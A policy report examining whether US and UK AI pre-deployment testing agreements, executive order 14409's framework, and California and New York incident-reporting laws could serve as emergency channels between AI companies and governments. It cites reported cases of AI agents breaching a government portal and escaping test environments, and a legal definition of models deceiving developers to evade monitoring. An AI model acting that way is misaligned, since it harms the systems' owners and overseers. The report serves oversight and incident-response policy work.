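# Pre-deployment testing agreements as crisis channels between AI companies and governments

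## The institutes, the agreements and what an urgent message needs

A pre-deployment testing agreement lets a government body test an advanced AI model before the company that built it releases it. The United States and the United Kingdom each have an institute that does this testing. By May 2026, five of the leading developers had signed agreements with the American institute. Most of the work is routine. A company hands over a model, and government evaluators try to find out what it can do and report their findings to the company.

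In a crisis, the same people might have to exchange urgent messages. A company might discover that its software had broken into a hospital's network, or a government might learn that somebody was about to steal a model, and either would need to tell the other that night. An urgent message here means a warning, request or instruction that loses much of its value if it arrives hours or days late. A crisis channel is a reliable way to send such messages. Whether the testing relationships could serve as one depends first on what the institutes are and what powers they have.

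### Two institutes that do not regulate

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study security risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the loss of human control over a very capable system, and social harms such as misinformation and bias. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dropped the work on bias and added a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised the danger of losing control with the prime minister in November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which contradicts Meyer's view that the institute had stopped looking at it. According to The Straits Times'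 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them.

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research body and a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its parent department may have changed. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the coordinating role on AI to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the institute's site still carried the older name at the end of that month. The government promised the institute a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but it lacks legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri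 (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) after the President's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards, and its task was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. President Trump repealed the order, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*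 describes the main job as more or less unchanged.

By October 2026 the American institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order now tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so "SI" in American official papers from late 2026 means AI.

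CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and helps industry write voluntary standards. Nothing in the remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lets it license a model, fine a company or order a halt. The page describes CAISSI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and collaborative research, but it is not clear that a company is meant to contact it in an emergency. It is also unclear how far CAISSI is still the primary contact, since in October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported.

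The institute's role in emergencies has so far been to help write guidance for them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, describes the assignment that NIST and CAISI received in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which was to work with industry so that standards and response frameworks cover AI. As one result, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents on 16 October 2026. According to the summary in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company first meets its legal reporting duties, including those to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily shares AI-specific information with CAISSI and the NSA. CAISSI, which knows the models best, is therefore told after the agencies that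 companies are legally required to notify.

### What the testing involves

Evaluators test for abilities that bear on national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Public versions of models often refuse the requests these tests depend on. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure their full capabilities. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Testing can also continue after release.

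UK AISI works in much the same voluntary way. It tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests. The tests therefore find problems that a developer needs to know about, but this doesn't show how quickly the developer hears of them.

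On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. An MOU is a written statement of shared intent that is not normally legally binding. Both MOUs provided for access to major new models before and after release, and NIST said that US AISI would work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five.

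### Why a testing agreement might double as a crisis channel

The first argument for using these relationships in an emergency is that the people involved already know each other. Someone who receives an alarming call from a stranger must first find out who is calling and whether the call is genuine. Evaluators and company staff who have worked on several models together can skip much of that. Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute gets access to the most capable models because of its "trusted relationships". The same trust might help get an urgent call answered. But the company's testing liaison, who has that trust, may not be the engineer who notices an intrusion at night or the executive who decides whether to tell anyone.

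Evaluators also understand the models. If a company reports that its agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) have escaped a test environment and are attacking an outside network, an official who has watched an earlier version attempt something similar can quickly judge whether the report is plausible and how bad the attack could get. Speed matters more here than in most emergencies. Participants in the May 2026 workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. But companies send models for testing when they are close to release, and an agent can go wrong months earlier, in training, when nobody outside the company has seen the model.

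A company that lets officials test an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, in some cases in a classified setting, has already had to solve part of the problem of sharing sensitive material with a government. It is less certain that the same arrangements would work for a two-line warning sent on a Sunday, since a secure laboratory may not have a duty officer to take the call.

Company heads and political leaders already speak to each other directly. On 28 November 2026 Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes him pressing both on what they were seeing in their research. But that conversation was about the general direction of the technology, and the Prime Minister had his own experts' advice to draw on. If a chief executive reported a live incident to a head of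 government, somebody on the government's side would still have to work out what the report meant. In Britain that would probably be UK AISI, which is a reason to connect the institute to the leaders' direct line rather than do without it.

### Four kinds of urgent message

Messages differ in who sends them and in what the recipient has to do. Four kinds cover most of what a crisis channel would carry:

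- A company reports that its agents have entered someone else's systems. Example: on a Saturday night a developer finds that an agent in a training run has got into a government health portal and gained access to files there.
- A company reports stolen model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Example: a security team sees that an intruder has copied the weights of an unreleased model that is very good at hacking.
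- An institute reports a dangerous finding during a test. Example: two days before a planned release, evaluators get a model to produce working instructions for a nerve agent.
- A government passes on a threat or asks a company to stop. Example: an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group has a login to a company's data centre and wants the company to disconnect the machines at once.

The health portal example resembles a real case. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal in June 2026, and Australian officials made this public in September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. That same month, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico reported the request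 from unnamed sources, and a British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that the administration had dropped the request. Nothing suggests that it was an emergency, but it shows that an instruction to a company may come from an office other than the one that tests its models.

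A company that reports a break-in by its own agents, or the theft of its weights, is admitting its own failure, so it has strong reason to wait until its lawyers know more. An institute with a dangerous finding has less to be embarrassed about, but it may be unsure of the result, and it knows that a false alarm will damage goodwill it depends on. When a government contacts a company, the company must verify the caller's identity and authority to make the request.

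Existing categories only partly fit these messages. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that bypass their operator's limits. This clearly covers agents that stray into a stranger's network, but not a human thief who copies model weights, because the AI system is then the target of the incident rather than its source. A developer might not know for some hours which of the two it was dealing with. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in all directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. An urgent message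 concerns a single event, as a report does, but it can travel either way, as shared information does, and the sender may have to send it before anyone knows whether the event meets the threshold for a report.

### Six requirements

The six requirements below provide a common measure for the evidence on agreements, laws, incidents and exercises. They were drawn up for this report and are not an official standard.

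1. A person reachable at any hour. A shared mailbox that staff read on weekdays fails this, and so does one named official who may be on a plane.
2. A sender permitted or obliged to speak. The engineer who sees the problem first may be under a confidentiality agreement, or may need a signature from someone who is asleep. A duty to notify (a binding obligation to tell a named authority of an incident within a set time) removes some of that hesitation.
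3. A recipient who can keep the message confidential. News of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers if it leaks, and a company that expects its report to reach competitors or the press will say less and say it later.
4. A recipient who understands and believes it. This is where the testing relationship ought to help most.
5. A recipient who can act on it or pass it to someone who can. Since neither institute can order a company to do anything, each would mostly have to pass the message on. UK AISI's directors can evidently get a letter to the Prime Minister. CAISSI's remit has it coordinating with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, but on evaluations and assessments, which is not the same as waking them up.
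6. A route that people have practised. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers run drills that include the reporting of incidents, and that they open channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them. A drill inside one company still leaves the call to the government untried.

The requirements do not matter equally in every case. If a model's weights are stolen, a leak could do as much damage as a delay of some hours. If AI agents are loose in a hospital's network, the company can tolerate a good deal of publicity as long as someone reaches the hospital in time. A route that meets four of the six requirements may still be much better than no route at all. Routine testing by itself is least likely to supply the person who answers at any hour and the practice, because evaluators can test a model very well for years without needing either.

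## What the agreements commit each party to

None of the published texts and announcements names a person to call in an emergency, sets a deadline for a reply or includes a provision for companies to report incidents. This finding is fairly firm for Britain, because the government has published three memoranda in full, but much weaker for the United States. NIST has announced agreements with five developers, but the full text of none of them appears to be public, so any of the five could contain an undisclosed emergency clause.

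### The American agreements

The August 2024 announcement is loosely worded. NIST did not publicly define the "major new models" that US AISI was to see, so a company could reasonably leave out a minor update or a model that only its own staff used. The institute and the companies were to study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. NIST wrote that the institute "plans to provide feedback" on possible safety improvements. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability just before a release could send a warning as feedback, but NIST set no deadline for the warning or the company's answer.

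The agreements still gave the government more than the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies had already made to the Biden administration. FedScoop pointed out that the government could now review the models and work on them with the companies.

By May 2026 the stated purposes had changed. NIST described the agreements as supporting information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. Most of this is information about what models can do, which officials don't need urgently. NIST also wrote that the agreements have the flexibility to "rapidly respond to continued AI advancements", by which it meant adapting to new and more capable models, not responding to incidents.

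CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact" does not fill the gap either. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the institute that role, and NIST does not present it as a term of any agreement. The role also belongs to an organisation whose leadership has changed quickly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that Chris Fall had recently become director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days. An agreement that named the director would have gone out of date almost at once. In November, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the renamed institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that calls its usual evaluator may therefore not know who else will hear the message.

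Very little is public about the renegotiation of the two older agreements. A government spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", but neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the changes. One hint is that NIST's 2024 announcement mentioned safety research and feedback prepared with the British institute, whereas its 2026 announcement mentioned national security and left out Britain. But a subject missing from a press release may still be in the agreement. The renegotiation also came before the news that summer that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies, reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). If those events led the parties to add a clause on incidents, they have not announced it.

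The fullest account from a company is Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft and NIST are to develop better methods of probing AI systems for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, with shared datasets and procedures that make the tests repeatable. The work builds on Microsoft's tools for detecting compromised models. People with that expertise would be useful during a break-in, but Microsoft describes a research programme and no arrangement for sending alerts.

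The texts of the agreements have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI may pass a company's warning to CISA or the FBI without asking the company first, whether a company may withdraw at any time, or whether evaluators must then return or destroy any models they hold. It is also unclear whether the agreements are legally binding. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, calls them voluntary, as NIST does, but a company can voluntarily sign a binding contract. A company that hands over a model with its safeguards removed would probably want enforceable confidentiality terms, whether in the MOU or in a separate contract.

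Another NIST agreement defines the purpose of testing narrowly. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* covers language models that outside providers submit to a NIST research programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), and under it NIST will not test the models for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". If a CAISI agreement had similar wording, a lawyer could argue that an emergency report was outside its scope. There is no evidence that any does, and tests for national security risks seem closer to oversight than ARIA's exploratory measurements are.

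### The British memoranda

The three published British memoranda are mainly about economic policy. The government party is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and UK AISI appears only as a research partner. Together the memoranda cover AI in public services, data centres, scientific tools and support for start-ups, and each has only a few sentences on security.

Those sentences became more specific during 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks through the company's existing partnership with AISI. One item of future work, headed "Situational awareness", refers to the Anthropic Economic Index rather than to knowing what is happening in an emergency. The index is data on how people use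 the company's models, which the government wants to use to track AI's effects on the economy.

The UK government's July 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* has a section on "technical information exchange". Under it, OpenAI and the government will work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" the "development of a new technical information sharing programme" with AISI, but the wording does not oblige either side to start one.

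Google DeepMind went furthest, in December. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and "enhanced technical information exchange on frontier AI capabilities and their real-world impacts", including on "emerging security risks". That phrase could cover a stolen model or an escaped agent if both sides wanted it to. But it appears in a passage about trends, alongside economic effects and signs of faster AI progress, and the memorandum has no procedure for handling a single event. The memorandum also doesn't define "priority", which might mean access before the public, access before other testers, or quick help from Google's engineers.

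The memorandum with Google DeepMind is also the only one of the three with detailed general terms. It runs for 36 months from the last signature, so until about the end of 2028, and has no clause on leaving early. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, signed for a department acting on behalf of the Crown, so moving responsibility for AI to another department probably would not end it. The two sides promise to obey data protection law and not to process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement, which could delay the sharing of evidence in an emergency. For example, if a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the most useful evidence might be logs full of patients' names, and a careful lawyer might withhold them until someone had found or written the right agreement. This memorandum is also the only one with contact details, which are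 postal addresses for the department in Whitehall and Google in California.

All three memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to" any binding agreements. The "without prejudice" wording leaves room for other, enforceable agreements between the same parties, but it doesn't prove that any exist, since a lawyer might add it as a precaution.

There is better evidence that separate access agreements exist. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI both mention existing partnerships with AISI, without giving their terms. Microsoft announced its own agreement with AISI in May 2026. It covers methods for testing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations, but its text does not appear to be public. The other companies probably have similar agreements, since OpenAI is unlikely to have let AISI test GPT-6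 Astra before release without written terms on who could see the model.

### Sharing between the two institutes

If a company warns the American or British institute, the other may need to know within hours. The two governments signed an MOU on cooperation between their institutes on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) only summarizes its key elements, so the full text is again missing. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models, as well as technical research. The institutes also intended to hold at least one joint test, on a publicly accessible model, and to explore staff exchanges. Testing a publicly accessible model avoids the hardest question, which is whether one institute may show the other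 what a company has given it in confidence.

The institutes later went further. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems, through joint evaluations with UK AISI. Both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made. This cooperation outlasted both of the governments that signed the MOU. The companies must also have agreed to let both institutes see some sensitive information, though each may have agreed for one project only. Standing permission would be far more useful in a crisis, because an American official who has to ask a company before calling London may find nobody available to approve it. The White House's reported request in September 2026 to delay British access to new models suggests that the official might need political permission as well.

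### Executive order 14409 and the August 2026 framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up another way for the government to examine unreleased models. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA uses the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework can ask whether its model is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners may receive the model well before the public does. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read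 as authorising a compulsory licence or approval.

Government access under the framework is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which protect the company against leaks from the government's side. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a concentration of sensitive model details in federal systems could become a target for attackers. If somebody stole a model from a government laboratory, the government would need to tell the developer within hours, even though the news would be embarrassing. The order has no clause on this, but the framework may have one.

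The order's closest equivalent to an operational channel is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury was to set it up with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so that they could find and confirm flaws and distribute repairs in order of priority. The clearinghouse would be a natural place for a company to report a serious weakness that its model had discovered in hospital software. It might be the wrong place to report that the company's own AI agents were inside the hospital's systems, because it was designed to handle patches.

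The White House has kept the framework private. An official said it "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Government staff went over it with companies in Washington on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that only participating companies would get the details. Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen by then. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor reported that those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Forlini (2026) wrote that companies had come to review the current draft, so the text may not have been quite final. The White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing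 AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, has tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act. It filed a request in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's case that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The lawsuit also sought the terms of participation and the contractual arrangements, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September but then declined to produce the key documents.

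Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages and withholds every one. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Its legal basis is also secret, because the record the government cites for it is a withheld draft executive order. By 30 October, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, the clearinghouse, the trusted partners and the legal authority. That request does not cover the testing agreements, so winning in court would probably not make them public.

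The government is withholding the framework partly under a national security exemption, which applies to classified information. In August, The Next Web had reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. A White House spokesperson quoted by TechRadar also defended keeping unclassified material secret: "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified the framework later, the August report may have been wrong, or the exemption may not apply. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

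Twenty-eight of the 30 withheld records are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, about which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework was complete. The government said it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received through ONCD. Companies were therefore already sending commercial secrets to a White House office that did not sign their testing agreements. A company that urgently needed to reach a senior official might try that office first. Such a company would want its warning kept private, so the secrecy that frustrates Protect Democracy might reassure it.

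The framework overlaps with the testing agreements but does not replace them. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations, and Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. The order does not mention CAISI, however. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The framework's tests cover only hacking, as Stanciuc noted, while CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The NSA's role is useful for a crisis channel because the agency should know a covered model's hacking abilities well. But if a company's agents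 were attacking a hospital, officials at both the NSA and CAISI might know its model, and no public document specifies which the company should call first.

Some companies and governments may not be part of the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries in the industry that firms the White House did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the terms. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, so UK AISI's position is also unclear.

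### The clauses side by side

In the table, "stated" means a published text or an announcement by one of the parties covers the point, at least in outline. "Absent" means the full memorandum is public and has no such clause. "Unknown" means the full text is not public and the announcements do not show whether it covers the point.

| Agreement | Access | Information exchange | Incident notification | Response time | Named contact | Confidentiality | Duration | Exit | Legal force |
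|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Anthropic (2024, since renegotiated) | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US–OpenAI (2024, since renegotiated) | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US–Google DeepMind (May 2026) | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
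| US–Microsoft (May 2026) | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US–xAI (May 2026) | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK–Anthropic (February 2025) | Absent | Stated: joint research, usage data | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: not binding |
| UK–OpenAI (July 2025) | Absent | Stated: "may include" a new programme | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated: not binding |
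| UK–Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Stated: "priority" | Stated: "enhanced" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, except for personal data | Stated: 36 months | Absent | Stated: not binding |
| UK–Microsoft (May 2026) | Stated | Stated: joint research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US–UK institutes (April 2024) | Stated: one joint test | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

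No entry is marked "stated" in the columns for incident notification, response time or named contact. For the American agreements, this may only reflect secrecy, and the first step would be to ask CAISI or a company whether the clauses exist. The British memoranda lack these clauses, but AISI's unpublished access agreements might contain them. Those agreements would be a more natural place for a telephone number, since evaluators and engineers, not ministers, use them.

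### What non-binding means in practice

A company that kept quiet about a break-in by its agents would not violate any of the three British memoranda, because none of them includes a request for reports. Making them binding would not change this, since there would still be no reporting clause for a court to enforce. If the government added a request for reports but left the memoranda non-binding, a company that ignored it would face no fine or lawsuit. In 2024, TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* similarly contrasted the voluntary American MOUs with SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that would have brought penalties. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part neither helps nor harms the company when it bids for government contracts, so officials could hardly cite the memorandum as a reason to penalise the company's silence when judging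 its bids.

The company could lose goodwill, and with it some practical help. Microsoft argues that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only governments have, and evaluators who felt deceived might offer less of it. The government can also apply pressure outside the agreements. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Separate reporting laws may also apply. But most of these losses follow only if somebody finds out, and managers may well hope in the first hours of an incident that nobody will.

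The agreements do not bind the government either, and this may discourage a company from reporting an accident more than the lack of penalties encourages it. Executive order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including with AI agents. The order is aimed at criminals, and an accident in training would probably lack the intent that such a crime requires. Even so, before anyone reported an accident, a company's lawyer would want to know that CAISSI would not forward the report to prosecutors. A non-binding memorandum could include that promise, but the company could not enforce it.

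Some defend this flexibility. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote to California lawmakers with concerns about SB-1047 and the risk that regulation would hold back AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, welcomed his company's agreement with US AISI and posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level". The companies had an obvious interest in avoiding penalties, but there is a reasonable case for their view. The government revised both of the older agreements without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Developers might be less willing to hand over models with their safeguards removed if every conversation could become evidence against them. A company under a strict legal duty may also wait until the deadline to send a short, carefully worded notice, when an informal call from an engineer would have given the evaluators more information sooner.

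That case is strongest for routine testing, where there is time to talk things over. In a crisis, an engineer needs to know whom to call and whether she is allowed to. A memorandum can specify both without being legally binding. Google DeepMind and the British government agreed on a period of exactly 36 months in a nonbinding memorandum, and they could have added a telephone number and a promise to answer calls within an hour.

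## Legal duties to report an incident, and who receives the report

California, New York and the European Union each require the developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. All three name an office to receive the report and set a deadline, while none of the published testing agreements sets one. None of the three names CAISI or UK AISI as the recipient. The two American laws define a reportable incident narrowly, so a company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems might not have to report it to either state unless somebody was hurt.

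### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
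- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The term covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
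- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, deception is the only kind of incident that is reportable without any harm. The theft of an unreleased model that is very good at hacking would normally become reportable only once somebody had been injured, and by then the thieves might have had the model for months.

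The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* still gave that deadline in November 2026. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control counts as one only after it has injured somebody. If an agent had interfered with a hospital's ventilators but no patient had yet been harmed, the company would have no deadline on a strict reading of the law, even though a warning would do the most good at that point. A court might read the law more broadly, since the legislature wrote that it wanted authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Most companies would presumably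 warn somebody anyway.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may forward them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CAISI could receive a report this way, but California has no duty to send it one. Foreign governments are not on the list, so UK AISI could not expect a copy.

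A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report. The maximum penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not mention them. A misleading public statement about catastrophic risk is a separate violation, so a large company that hid an incident and then falsely reassured the public could be penalised for both.

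SB 53 may help an employee who wants to report an incident more than it helps a company that would rather keep quiet. If an employee's job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the developer may not punish them for telling a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. CAISI is part of a federal department, so it seems to qualify as a federal authority. An engineer who noticed an intrusion but didn't manage these risks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

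### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it covers the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law.

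The main difference is speed. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second trigger, a company could put off the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The report goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

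New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, with the same gap. The department says this notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). California's 15-day rule is only "subject to" its 24-hour rule, so a lawyer could argue that one notice is enough.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires each large developer to give the state names and contact details for a first, second and third point of contact, a provision that the published testing agreements lack. These contacts handle inquiries about the act from DIGIT or "other governmental entities", which could include CAISSI. If one is unavailable, the state can try another. But the act does not require any of them to answer at night, and it does not give the company a matching list of officials to call. The company submits its reports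 through an online portal.

New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. DIGIT may share them with other governmental bodies, but the act does not specify whether a foreign body such as UK AISI would count. DIGIT must also consider sending them to the state's attorney general, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Because a report could reach the attorney general, a company's lawyers would want to check every sentence before it went out.

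DIGIT may not need CAISSI to interpret the incident reports it receives. The Paypers reports that New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. If the centre also advised on incidents, the state would have its own technical help, though the centre's staff may never have tested the model involved. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits.

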